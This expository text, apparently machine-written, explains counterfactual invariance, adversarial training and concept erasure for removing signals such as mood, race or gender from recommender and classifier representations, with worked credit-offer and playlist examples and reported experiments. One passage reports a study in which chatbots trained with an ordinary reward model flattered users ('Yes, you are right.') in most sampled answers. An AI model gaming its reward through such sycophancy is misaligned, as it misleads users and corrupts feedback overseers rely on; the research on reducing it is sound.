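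A score can be counterfactually invariant to mood even when it includes a forbidden effect. Suppose distress always leads a user to search for quiet songs, which adds a point to the playlist's score, and to browse late, which subtracts one. The score is the same whether or not the user is distressed, but only because the forbidden effect of browsing late cancels the allowed effect of the search.

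### What an invariant system looks like in data

Nobody can observe counterfactual invariance directly, because each session happens in only one mood. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) derives the statistical pattern that an invariant system must show in ordinary data. The method requires a record of the nuisance variable (the one that should not matter) or of a stand-in for it.

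A user's record can be divided into three parts by their causal relation to mood, the nuisance variable, and to the outcome, which is whether the user accepts the offer. Mood does not affect the first part, which includes a bill due. Mood affects the second part, such as the hour of browsing, but this part does not itself influence acceptance. The third part is affected by mood and also influences acceptance, as when distress leads a user to read about loans and the reading persuades them to take one. A decision is counterfactually invariant to mood if and only if it depends solely on the first part.

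The expected pattern depends on the causal graph. In the causal-direction graph, the record influences the outcome, as when the text of a product review leads readers to vote it helpful. In the anti-causal graph, the outcome influences the record, as when a reviewer's star rating shapes what they write.

In both graphs, the nuisance and the outcome can also be associated without either causing the other. They may have a common cause (confounding), or whether a case is included in the data may depend on both (selection). For example, if only excellent horror films but most romantic comedies attract 100 reviews, genre and rating will be associated in a dataset of films with at least 100 reviews.

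Theorem 3.2 of the paper gives the condition that a counterfactually invariant f must meet:

- Anti-causal graph: f(X) ⊥ M | Y.
- Causal-direction graph, possibly with confounding but without selection: f(X) ⊥ M.
- Causal-direction graph, possibly with selection but without confounding, and with a purely spurious association: f(X) ⊥ M | Y.

An association is purely spurious if the full record does not help predict the outcome once we know mood and the part of the record that mood does not affect.

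These conditions follow from the graphs. In the causal-direction graph without selection, nothing links the bill to mood, so the two are independent. Looking only at users who accepted creates a link, because if an accepting user had no bill due, distress becomes a more likely explanation for the acceptance. In the anti-causal graph, the unaffected part of the record is linked to mood only through the outcome, so holding the outcome fixed removes the link.

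A useful system usually cannot meet both conditions. Suppose a credit rule reaches a share a of the users who would accept and a share r of those who would refuse, whatever their mood. The rule is then independent of mood given the outcome, and it reaches 0.12a + 0.88r of distressed users and 0.04a + 0.96r of calm ones. These shares differ by 0.08(a − r), so they are equal only if a = r. A rule that meets both conditions is therefore no better than chance at finding users who would accept. Veitch and colleagues warn that enforcing the wrong condition may fail to encourage invariance or discard more information than necessary.

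In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) extended the correspondence to calibration, Y ⊥ M | D, which requires people who get the same decision to have the same outcomes on average in both groups. They built a counterfactually fair predictor for census income data with a simulated protected trait. When the trait distorted the recorded outcomes, the predictor's gap was 0.0005 on demographic parity but 0.09 on equalized odds. When selection depended on the outcome, the gap was 0.13 on demographic parity and 0.002 on equalized odds. An auditor using the wrong measure would therefore have found bias in a counterfactually fair predictor.

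### Experiments on product reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested their theorem by training BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They added a penalty that grows with the distance between the model's predictions for the two values of the nuisance variable. A marginal penalty compares all reviews and pushes the predictions towards independence from that variable, while a conditional penalty compares reviews with the same outcome and pushes the predictions towards independence given the outcome. An adversary could replace either penalty.

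In a synthetic test, a coin toss decided which of two meaningless endings to attach to common words such as "the" in reviews. The model had to predict whether a review's rating was high. The researchers selected 13,315 training reviews so that the ending matched the rating in only 30% of cases, which made the endings useful for prediction. They treated the graph as anti-causal because reviewers write to explain their rating, so the theorem favours the conditional penalty. When they swapped the endings, the predicted rating changed in 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best marginal one. Marginal penalties strong enough to do well on this test also made the model much less accurate.

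The more natural test used sentiment as the nuisance variable: one or two stars counted as negative, and four or five as positive. One model, trained on 58,393 reviews, predicted whether readers found a review helpful, which is a causal-direction task. Another, trained on 157,616 reviews, predicted whether the product was tagged "Clothing", which is an anti-causal task because the product shapes the text. Sentiment and outcome again matched in only 30% of training cases.

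The researchers then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. The penalty that matched the causal graph made predictions less sensitive to the swap, but the marginal penalty made them more sensitive in the clothing task.

The matching penalty also helped when the association between sentiment and outcome changed. Without a penalty, the helpfulness model did worse than chance on reviews in which sentiment and outcome matched 80% of the time. Models with the matching penalty did better on those reviews but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

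These results support the theorem, but swapping adjectives only imitates a change of sentiment. A reviewer in a different mood might have written about different things, or written nothing. It would be even harder to edit the record of a distressed person's evening to match the one they would have left if they had been calm.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied both penalties to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred answer with 80% probability and to the rejected answer otherwise. A chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model flattered the user in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67% of test prompts. The marginal penalty reduced that share to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.78%.

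The causal graph in their paper calls for the marginal penalty. However, whether they added the phrase depended on which answer was preferred, so a model that judged only the content would satisfy the conditional requirement but not the marginal one. The theorem would therefore predict the better result for the conditional penalty. On film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced accuracy below that of the ordinary reward model, while the marginal penalty raised it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead separates factors that should affect the reward from those that should not, such as an answer's length.

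### Why passing the test does not prove invariance

A system that takes mood as an input could show the credit offer to distressed users by day and to calm users at night. If the offer reaches 20% of each group, the system meets independence. It also meets independence given the outcome if, within each mood, the hour is unrelated to acceptance.

Whether the rule treats the same person alike in both moods depends on how each person responds to distress. If distress only ever makes people browse later, 20% of users browse late in either mood, 20% in neither, and 60% only when distressed. The 40% whose browsing hour never changes then get the offer in one mood and not in the other. The same log would also result if 80% of users browsed late only when distressed and 20% only when calm, but then every user would get the same decision in both moods.

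Fawkes and Evans proved that this problem is general. For a yes-or-no decision, no set of independence conditions bounds how often the decision would stay the same if the nuisance variable changed. They also proved that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant decisions are those based on variables that the nuisance does not affect. If mood affects everything in the record, an invariant decision must be constant. The platform in the running example logs only the hour, so it would have to show the credit offer to everybody or to nobody.

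Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the distinction between the two hardly matters, because any algorithm with demographic parity needs only a trivial change to become counterfactually fair. In their experiments, two simple benchmarks beat three existing counterfactual fairness algorithms on fairness, accuracy and efficiency.

Silva (2024) rejected the equivalence of demographic parity and counterfactual fairness in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, such as that distress adds exactly 30 minutes to everyone's session. If distress adds 30 minutes on average but affects some people more than others, subtracting 30 can still equalise the distressed and calm groups without giving each person the decision they would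 have got when calm. Silva notes that no experiment can distinguish these two cases.

Anthis and Veitch obtain an equivalence in some graphs, but they assume that no causal effects exactly cancel. Exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence in nature, but it is much less surprising in a model trained to pass an independence test, because the penalty rewards any cancellation that makes the groups look alike. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient for invariance, so a failed test can rule out invariance if the assumed graph is right, but a pass cannot establish it.

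### Which graph fits purchases

Of these graphs, the causal-direction graph with confounding probably fits purchase data best. A user's circumstances and browsing come before the user accepts an offer and can influence that choice, and common causes such as money worries affect both mood and borrowing. If so, the condition to enforce is that the decision is independent of mood.

However, someone who has already decided to borrow may search for loans because of that decision, which makes the graph anti-causal. Researchers disagree about the causal direction even for reviews. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, point out that some people choose a rating and then justify it, while others describe their experience and then choose a rating. According to *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (2024), the standard Yelp and Amazon datasets don't show which process produced each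 review. Purchase logs don't show whether the decision to buy came before the search, either.

The choice also depends on how users were selected into the data. A platform learns who accepts an offer only from users who saw it, so if an earlier model showed the offer mostly at night, distressed users will be overrepresented in the log. Anthis and Veitch found that when selection depends on the inputs, as it does here, calibration should be used instead.

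The most serious difficulty is that mood affects what people buy. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, hold that invariance is a sensible goal only if the nuisance variable does not cause the outcome. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) explicitly requires, in one part of its restatement of Theorem 3.2, that changing the nuisance leave the outcome unchanged. Purchases do not meet this requirement. Luo, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* that the same user may decide differently about the same item because of mood, and in the running example, distress triples the acceptance of credit.

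An invariant rule based on the bill would still be independent of mood, because an arrow from mood to acceptance does not connect mood to the bill. But the company can no longer argue that invariance merely removes a misleading correlation, because mood does help predict who will borrow. A lender that ignores mood gives up accurate information for ethical reasons.

Mood and lasting tastes can also share a cause, such as the new baby. An invariant playlist may then violate independence, and enforcing independence would be too strict. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method.

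Behnam and Wang (2026) present a method that tries to learn the right graph from the data in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*. The method tests three candidate conditions during training and gives more weight to those that the model can satisfy while still predicting well. It needs data from at least two environments, such as different hospitals, that differ in enough ways to tell the graphs apart. It also assumes that one of three graphs is correct, corresponding to the three families that Wang and Veitch identified. None of these graphs has a direct arrow from the nuisance variable to the outcome, so the method could select a graph for purchase data that leaves out the effect of distress on borrowing.

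## Adversarial training: how it removes a signal and how much remains

Independence from mood is probably the condition that best fits purchase data, and adversarial training is one way to train a model towards it. The company trains a second model, the adversary, to predict the unwanted attribute from the first model's representation of a user, and adjusts the first model so that these predictions get worse. Researchers have used this method to try to remove information about race, gender, age and facial expression, and have usually found that some of the signal remains.

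### How the training works

The model being trained has two parts. An encoder h turns the record x of a session into a representation h(x), and a task head c computes the prediction from it, such as the probability that the user will accept an offer. The adversary a takes the same representation and predicts the attribute z, which here is mood. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, write the two goals as follows:

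- Adversary: minimise L(a(h(x)), z).
- Encoder and task head: minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − L(a(h(x)), z).

L is the loss, which grows as predictions get worse, and y is the true outcome. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's score improves when the adversary's predictions get worse. This is a min-max problem, since the encoder minimises a quantity that the adversary maximises.

A gradient reversal layer, which Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced in 2015, lets an ordinary training program handle both goals at once. Training computes gradients, which measure how a small change in each of the network's weights would change the loss, and passes them back from the output to the earlier layers. The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient coming back by −λ. The adversary therefore still learns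 to predict mood, while the encoder learns to make mood harder to predict.

The strength setting λ determines how much the adversary's loss counts. For a recommender that stores a vector p for each user, Resheff and colleagues use the update

p ← p − α(∂L_task/∂p − λ ∂L_adversary/∂p),

where α is the size of the step. With λ = 0 this is an ordinary recommender, and a negative λ would train the vector to reveal the attribute.

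In the running example, suppose the platform logs the hour and whether a bill is due, and every training session is labelled with the user's mood. Without an adversary, the model shows the credit offer to everyone with a bill due and to late-night users without one, so 90% of distressed users and 60% of calm ones see it. Keeping the hour in the representation reduces the task loss by 0.006 bits per session, but it reduces a well-trained adversary's loss by 0.236 bits. Once λ exceeds 0.006/0.236, or about 0.03, the encoder does better without the hour. The model then relies on the bill alone, and the offer reaches half of the distressed users and half of the calm ones.

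### What a perfect adversary would guarantee

If even the best possible adversary could predict mood from the representation no better than from the base rate of distress, the representation would be statistically independent of mood. Any decision computed from the representation alone would also be independent of mood. This would apply to every task head added later, including one for the playlist, where the company may want mood to count.

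Such a representation does not guarantee independence given the outcome, even if the data contain equal numbers of every combination of attribute and outcome. Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that it does, but that step of their proof fails. Suppose half of the users in each mood would accept an offer. Among distressed users, the offer reaches 80% of those who would accept and 20% of those who would refuse. Among calm users, it reaches 60% of those who would accept and 40% of those who would refuse. Half of each group gets the offer, so plain independence holds, but a user who would accept is more likely to get it when distressed. The adversary would have to receive the outcome as well to secure independence given the outcome. Fawkes and Evans showed that no independence condition ensures that the same person would get the same decision in both moods, so neither kind of adversary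 can ensure this.

In practice, adversarial training does not achieve even plain independence. An adversary is a network of a particular size and type, so it can miss patterns that another classifier would find. It also learns while the encoder is changing. The encoder only has to change the patterns the adversary currently relies on, so the information may survive in another form. A low adversary score can also mean that the adversary was poorly trained.

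Researchers therefore test the finished model by freezing the encoder and training a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the encoder's representations. They measure leakage as how much the attacker beats chance. Using such a test, Resheff and colleagues found that setting λ too high can increase leakage. With vectors of 50 numbers and λ = 1, a classifier identified the gender of 86.0% of users, compared with 77.8% without an adversary. They suspect that a high learning rate made the training diverge. With vectors of 10 numbers and the same λ, none of the standard classifiers they tried did appreciably better than always guessing "male".

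### Mutual-information penalties and linear erasure

A mutual-information penalty replaces the adversary's loss with an estimate of how much information the representation h shares with the attribute z. This mutual information, I(h; z) = E[log p(h, z) / (p(h)p(z))], is zero only if the two are independent. It usually can't be computed exactly, so *LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict the attribute and calculates an upper bound from its predictions. The bound is guaranteed only if that network predicts well enough, so the penalty has much the same weakness as an adversary.

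Linear erasure needs no contest between networks. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain and extend, edits finished representations with one formula:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is the representation, μ is the average representation, and Σ describes how the representation's numbers vary together. Working from the right, the formula subtracts the average and rescales the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread. P then keeps only the part along the direction in which the average distressed session differs from the average calm one. The formula undoes the rescaling on that part and subtracts it from x. Distressed and calm sessions then have the same average representation, which is exactly the condition under which no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant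 guess. Among all linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the representations least.

The guarantee covers only linear predictors, and only the data used to fit the formula. If distressed users had either very short or very long sessions and calm users had medium ones, the two groups' average session lengths could be equal, but a rule with two cut-offs would still separate them. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example with four points, which a curved boundary still separates after LEACE.

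He and colleagues also found leakage that a simple check would miss. They used LEACE to remove signs of a chest tube from representations of X-rays meant for diagnosing a collapsed lung. The tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attack on the erased representations did worse overall than a guess based on the diagnosis alone. Similarly, a lender's representation might reveal little about distress among all users but more among those who accept.

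Nonlinear erasers remove more of the signal than linear ones, but their guarantees are weaker. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that classifiers fell to near-random accuracy in some configurations, and that recovering the attribute became harder as the eraser kept fewer dimensions of the representation. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train a second network to rebuild the original representation from the erased one plus the attribute. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased representation is independent of the attribute, then the attribute is completely erased and nothing else is lost. However, training may not reach that point, and the proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping, which is doubtful when the attribute is mood and the information to keep is taste.

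### Tweets: an adversary at chance, an attacker above it

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether an attribute is gone once the adversary does no better than chance. They trained a network on 166,000 tweets to predict whether each was positive or negative, with labels based on emojis they had deleted from the text. They used an adversary to try to remove information about the writer's race. The data contained equal numbers of each race and each sentiment, so a random guess would be right half the time. When the network was trained without an adversary, an attacker identified race from its representation in 64.5% of cases.

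During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy soon dropped to around 50% and stayed there. It was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. A new attacker of the same design, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, an attacker reached 59.7%. Compared with the original 64.5%, adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage on the tweets it used but only about a third on new ones. Accuracy on sentiment fell from 67.4% to 64.7%.

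Overfitting cannot fully explain the remaining signal, because attackers also beat chance on the tweets used to train the encoder and adversary. Rare words may be part of the explanation. The researchers found that tweets whose author's race nearly every attacker got right tended to contain rarer words, which the encoder had had fewer chances to adjust. If the same holds for behaviour, an unusual sign of distress could survive training that removes a common one such as late-night browsing.

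Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Making the adversary larger did not reduce leakage on this task, and raising λ to 3 increased the attacker's accuracy to 60.2%. At λ = 5, the sentiment classifier did no better than chance. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten, the model failed to learn the main task.

The researchers also built a version of the data in which race and sentiment were correlated. This is closer to credit, where distress and acceptance are also correlated. Without an adversary, the attacker's accuracy was 73.5%. One adversary reduced it to 60.6%, and five reduced it to 58.6%, while accuracy on sentiment fell from 79.5% to 71.5%.

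### Faces blinded to emotion

*Learning Emotional-Blinded Face Representations* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2020) applied these methods to emotion. It started with a network trained to recognise people, whose representations also revealed facial expressions although it had not been trained to detect them. The emotion data covered 230 people and six expressions: neutral, happy, sad, disgusted, angry and surprised. A random guess would be right 16.7% of the time.

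The study compared two methods. SensitiveNets adds layers to the network and trains them so that an emotion classifier labels every face "neutral", then retrains the classifier and repeats. Learning not to Learn retrains the network itself with a mutual-information penalty, using gradient reversal. The attackers, which were classifiers trained to recover the emotion, were a neural network, a support vector machine (which separates classes by the widest possible gap) and a random forest (which combines many decision trees). The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

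| Prediction | Original | SensitiveNets | Learning not to Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, support vector machine | 88.1 | 16.7 | 25.0 |
| Emotion, neural network | 88.1 | 59.6 | 41.6 |
| Emotion, random forest | 77.4 | 58.3 | 44.7 |
| Identity | 96.8 | 96.3 | 59.4 |
| Gender | 99.2 | 98.9 | 72.7 |

When tested with the support vector machine alone, SensitiveNets appeared to remove emotion completely, with almost no loss in the ability to recognise people. But the neural network still identified emotion correctly more than three times as often as chance. Learning not to Learn left less emotion for the neural network and the third attacker to detect, but it ruined the representation for recognising people, its original purpose. Emotion may have been hard to remove partly because it was spread throughout the original representation. A classifier given a random tenth of that representation's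 numbers still identified about 70% of expressions.

Peña and colleagues suggest that an accuracy below 60% may be low enough to prevent unwanted use. That might be true for someone who wants to know how one particular person feels, but an advertiser can profit from a much weaker signal because it makes a small gain on each of millions of users.

They also measured the effect on decisions, which few of these studies do. They trained classifiers to judge attractiveness from photographs of celebrities, chosen so that 70% of the attractive faces and 30% of the others were smiling. Among faces that people had labelled attractive, a classifier using the original representation judged 84.2% of the smiling ones and 66.7% of the rest to be attractive, a gap of 17.5 percentage points. SensitiveNets reduced the gap to 8.3 points, so incomplete removal still halved the bias. Learning not to Learn reduced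 it only to 13.3 points, although the neural network and the random forest could recover less emotion from its representations than from those of SensitiveNets. An attacker's accuracy in predicting an attribute is therefore a poor guide to how much decisions depend on it.

The emotion data from the 230 people had unusually clean labels because each photograph was taken under controlled conditions and showed a recognisable expression. Distress in a browsing log is much harder to label, and someone who smiles may not be happy.

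### Gender and age in recommenders

Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test on a modern recommender in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*. Their system, Adv-MultVAE, adds an adversary to MultVAE, a recommender that compresses each user's history into a short vector and reconstructs the history from it. They tried to remove gender from the vectors of 6,040 film viewers in the MovieLens dataset and 19,972 music listeners. To keep men, the larger group, from dominating, they repeated women's records in the training data and reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the attacker's accuracy for women and for men and is 0.5 at chance.

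The attacker's balanced accuracy fell from 0.707 to 0.572 on films and from 0.717 to 0.609 on music. At every strength setting tested, the attacker's accuracy stayed above the adversary's. Recommendation quality also fell, as measured by NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when items the user chose appear nearer the top of the list. It dropped from 0.621 to 0.593 for films and from 0.211 to 0.206 for music.

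Ganhör and colleagues blame most of this loss on how they selected the models. They took the ordinary recommender from early in training, when its NDCG was highest, and the adversarial one from late in training, when the adversary did worst but both systems had begun to overfit. An ordinary recommender taken from the end of training scored 0.591 and 0.206, about the same as the adversarial one. This suggests that removing gender did little direct harm to performance. But a company cannot use the better early version if that version still reveals gender, so in practice it still bears the loss.

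Some of the same researchers gave a different explanation in a follow-up, *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues, 2024), attributing a drop of about 3% in NDCG to removing gender. Their system used one adversary for gender and another for age. On films, the gender attacker's balanced accuracy fell from 69.8% to 57.1% and NDCG fell from 0.627 to 0.612. On music, balanced accuracy fell from 67.0% to 52.8% and NDCG from 0.475 to 0.459. The researchers tried strength settings up to 800 because the recommender's loss and the adversaries' losses were on very different scales, so a setting that works in one system is a poor guide to what will work in another.

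By 2025, researchers were calling this task attribute unlearning, to distinguish it from deleting a person's records from the training data. In *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reran their earlier experiments on methods that edit a recommender after training. One method makes individual users harder to tell apart. On MovieLens, it reduced a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 75.7% to 59.8%, but raised the accuracy of boosted decision trees, a standard classifier that adds many small trees one after another, from 71.7% to 99.97%. Testing with neural networks alone would have missed this increase.

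In the same experiments, adversarial training with one recommender reduced the neural attacker's accuracy from 75.7% to 53.0% on the larger MovieLens dataset but raised it from 66.1% to 70.9% on the smaller one. Li and colleagues treat lower accuracy as better even when it is below chance. With another of their editing methods, the tree-based attacker was right only 37.7% of the time on the smaller dataset. If the attribute has two values, an attacker who noticed this could reverse every guess and be right 62.3% of the time, which is why Elazar and Goldberg counted below-chance scores as leakage.

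The mutual-information method of Yu and colleagues did better than adversarial training in their comparison. With LightGCN, a recommender that works on the network of links between users and items, it reduced the attacker's balanced accuracy on gender from 71.3% to 51.2% and left NDCG almost unchanged. The adversarial method of Escobedo and colleagues reduced the attacker's accuracy only to 64.2% and cut NDCG by more than half, though the comparison may be unfair because that method was designed for MultVAE. Its results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points in the attacker's accuracy across ten runs on the smaller MovieLens dataset.

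*FedAU2* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies recommenders that keep each user's data on the user's phone and send only model updates to a server. Adversarial training is especially unstable in this setting, so the method reverses the gradient only when the adversary has guessed the attribute correctly. The attacker's balanced accuracy on gender fell from 0.703 to 0.514 in one recommender but only from 0.709 to 0.628 in another. All attackers on the user representations were small neural networks, so these figures do not rule out a result like the one with boosted trees.

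The same study found that training the adversary can leak the user's true attribute, because the updates that a phone sends for this training depend on it. A server could recover gender from these updates with up to 90% accuracy, and adding noise in two places reduced this to 58%. A platform that trained an adversary on mood in this way could reveal users' moods to its own server.

### What a small remainder can do

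In the running example, even a modest leak can change who sees the credit offer. Suppose the platform logs only the hour, and training has blurred it until an attacker is only as accurate as the one on Ganhör and colleagues' film data. This attacker flags 57.2% of distressed sessions and 42.8% of calm ones. Users accept the offer in 6.9% of flagged sessions and 5.9% of the others. The platform's threshold of 6% lies between these rates, so a model using the blurred signal shows the offer to 57% of distressed users and 43% of calm ones.

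If the log also records whether a bill is due, the same leak changes no decisions, because users with a bill due are above the threshold and users without one are below it, whether or not their session is flagged. The effect of a leak therefore depends on the decision as well as on the attacker's score.

More thorough removal can also harm the people it was meant to protect. If the platform logs only the hour and training pushes the attacker's accuracy below about 56%, the model shows the offer to everybody, as it would if the company deleted the hour. That includes the 43% of distressed users who would not have seen the offer under the leakier model.

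An attacker's score gives only a lower limit on leakage, and that limit is only as good as the strongest attacker tried. It can't prove that a signal is gone, because a different attacker might still find it. The experiments suggest training several kinds of classifier from scratch, testing them on new data, and checking separately among people with the same outcome. For mood, an attacker should also be able to combine signals, because a late-night session and a deleted post together reveal much more about distress than either does alone.

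### Labels for the attribute

All of these methods require labels for the attribute during training. The adversary learns from them, LEACE uses them to compare group averages, and a mutual-information penalty uses them to estimate how much information the representation shares with the attribute. Resheff and colleagues acknowledge that their method can hide only attributes known during training, and add that hiding every factor behind people's choices would be infeasible.

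The quality of the labels varied between experiments. Gender in the film and music data came from user profiles. For the tweets, another model predicted race from the user's location and choice of words. Adversarial training on such labels removes whatever predicts the label, which may differ from what correlates with the real attribute.

Labelling is harder for mood than for gender. One gender label serves for a user's whole history, but a mood label may be out of date within hours. A platform would need labels for many separate sessions, and users may be least willing to answer questions when they are most distressed. If only volunteers supplied labels, the adversary would learn how distress shows in their behaviour, which may differ from other people's. Some researchers have tried using substitutes for labels. Without labels or a good substitute, a platform cannot train the adversary or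 the attacker that would test how much its model still reveals about mood.

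## What independence costs when mood and taste are confounded

Suppose a platform did have reliable mood labels and training removed every trace of mood from its representations. Its decisions would be fully independent of mood, which is more than adversarial training usually achieves, but distressed users in the running example would be worse off than before.

### Equal treatment without protection

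Because the hour reveals mood, the model has to ignore it, just as if the company had deleted the hour from the data. With average acceptance rates of 6.4% for the credit offer and 29% for the playlist, the company shows everybody the offer and nobody the playlist.

| Share of users who see it | System with mood input | System using the hour | System independent of mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit offer, distressed | 100% | 80% | 100% |
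| Credit offer, calm | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Playlist, distressed | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Playlist, calm | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Compared with the system that uses the hour, the number of distressed users who take the credit rises from 29 to 36 per 1,000 sessions, and the number of calm users who take it rises from about 6 to 28. Another 120 distressed users lose a playlist they would have played. Independence restricts only the difference between the two groups, so a platform can satisfy it by showing everyone the harmful offer.

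The result reverses if the average acceptance rate is below the break-even probability. If an accepted offer is worth $10 and the advertising slot could earn 70 cents from another ad, rather than 60, the break-even probability is 7%. The independent system then shows the credit offer to nobody, while the system using the hour still shows it late at night, when 9.1% accept. Independence protects distressed users in this case, but only because the other ad pays ten cents more.

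The result also depends on q, the share of sessions that are distressed. Average acceptance is 4% + 8% × q for the credit offer and 20% + 30% × q for the playlist. At the original thresholds, the credit offer disappears when q is below 25%, and the playlist appears when q reaches a third, so no value of q both removes the credit offer and adds the playlist. When q is 30%, users get the credit offer but not the playlist, which is the worse result in both cases.

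Independence works better when the platform also has information unrelated to its users' mood, such as whether a bill is due, because it can still use that information to choose between users.

### A lower bound on errors

Even a platform with excellent data loses accuracy when it makes its predictions independent of mood. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on this loss. For a yes-or-no prediction that is independent of group membership,

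Err(distressed) + Err(calm) ≥ |P(Y = 1 | distressed) − P(Y = 1 | calm)|.

Err is the share of a group for whom the prediction is wrong. The right-hand side is the gap between the groups' base rates, the shares who would accept. For the playlist it is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so at least one group must have an error rate of 15% or more.

Suppose the system predicts acceptance for a share s of users, which must be the same in both groups. Half of the distressed users and a fifth of the calm users would accept, so the system must be wrong about at least |0.5 − s| of the distressed users and |0.2 − s| of the calm users. These two error rates add up to at least 0.3, the distance between 0.5 and 0.2.

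Even a system that knew exactly who would accept would make mistakes if its predictions had to be independent of mood. It could predict acceptance for 20% of each group, which would be correct for every calm user but would wrongly predict refusal for 30% of distressed users. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, point to the extreme case, in which the hidden attribute and the outcome coincide. If all distressed users wanted quiet songs and no calm user did, a representation with no information about mood would also have no information about who wanted the songs.

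The bound explains little of the loss in the running example. Showing the playlist to nobody gives error rates of 50% and 20%, which sum to 0.7. The system with the mood input has the same error rates, because it shows the playlist to all distressed users and half of them refuse it. Withholding the playlist from distressed users is worse than showing it only if a missed playlist matters more than an unwanted one, as the 30% threshold implies. The bound matters more to a platform that could otherwise predict individual users' choices well.

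For the credit offer, the word "error" is misleading. It includes not offering a loan to someone who would accept only because they are distressed, and the company should want its system to withhold that offer. Zhao and Gordon's bound measures how far predictions must depart from what people would accept, and that departure is a drawback only when the acceptance deserves respect.

If the system reaches one group more often than the other, the minimum sum of errors falls by the difference. For a playlist that reached distressed users 10 percentage points more often, the minimum would be 0.2. Zhao and Gordon also tested the trade-off on US census records, training a network to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. In those records, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. Without an adversary, the two error rates summed to 0.275, and the network predicted a high income 18.9 percentage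 points more often for one sex than for the other. An adversary reduced this difference to 3.2 points and raised the sum of errors to only 0.295. Making the adversary ten times stronger reduced the difference by only another 0.4 points but raised the sum to 0.360.

An alternative goal is to equalise error rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that this goal, unlike independence, does not rule out a perfect predictor when base rates differ. But it is poorly suited to mood. The playlist's error rate among distressed users is 50% whatever the platform does, because the platform cannot tell which half would accept. The platform could equalise the rates by showing the playlist to a random half of calm users, but this would raise their error rate from 20% to 50% without helping anyone.

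When base rates differ, a rule that is independent of mood both overall and among users with the same outcome does no better than chance. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved the same for whole representations and calculated what an approximate version costs:

signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / gap in base rates.

For a yes-or-no decision, the signal is the share of accepters who see the item minus the share of refusers who see it. ε is the difference in reach between the groups, and ρ is the larger of that difference among accepters and that difference among refusers. A playlist that reached 70% of accepters and 20% of refusers would have a signal of 0.5, so ε and ρ would have to add up to at least 0.15. For credit, where the base rates differ by only 0.08, the same signal would require a sum of at least 0.04.

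In experiments on income and criminal-justice data, adversarial training and two similar methods mostly lost far more signal than the bound requires. A method that sets a separate, partly random threshold for each group reached the bound over part of the range. However, it needs the user's group as an input to each decision, so a platform using it for mood would have to detect distress in every session.

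### When night work explains both mood and taste

So far we have assumed that distress causes the higher demand for the playlist, but the log would look the same if something else caused both the distress and the demand. Suppose the late-night users, 38.9% of whom accept the playlist, work nights. Night work makes many of them distressed and also gives them a taste for quiet songs after a shift, but their mood has no effect on whether they press play.

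The platform cannot tell this case from the original one, because its log contains only hours and acceptances. If it removes the hour to make its decisions independent of mood, it again predicts 29% for everyone and shows the playlist to nobody. Per 1,000 sessions, 148 people who would have played the playlist lose it, although their mood did not affect their choice. Losing a job can affect borrowing in the same two ways, by making someone miserable and by giving them a sound reason to want a cheap loan until they find work.

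Mood labels would help tell these explanations apart. Calm users would accept the playlist more often at night than by day if night work explains the demand, but equally often at both times if distress does. Adversarial training does not use this comparison. It penalises anything that predicts distress, including night work, whether or not night work also reflects a lasting taste.

### Confounding in working recommenders

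A common cause can also distort the data a platform learns from. In a recommender, hidden confounding occurs when an unrecorded factor affects both what users see and how they respond. The logged responses then differ from those the platform would get if it showed the item to everyone. Luo and colleagues note that nobody can test from the data whether such a factor exists.

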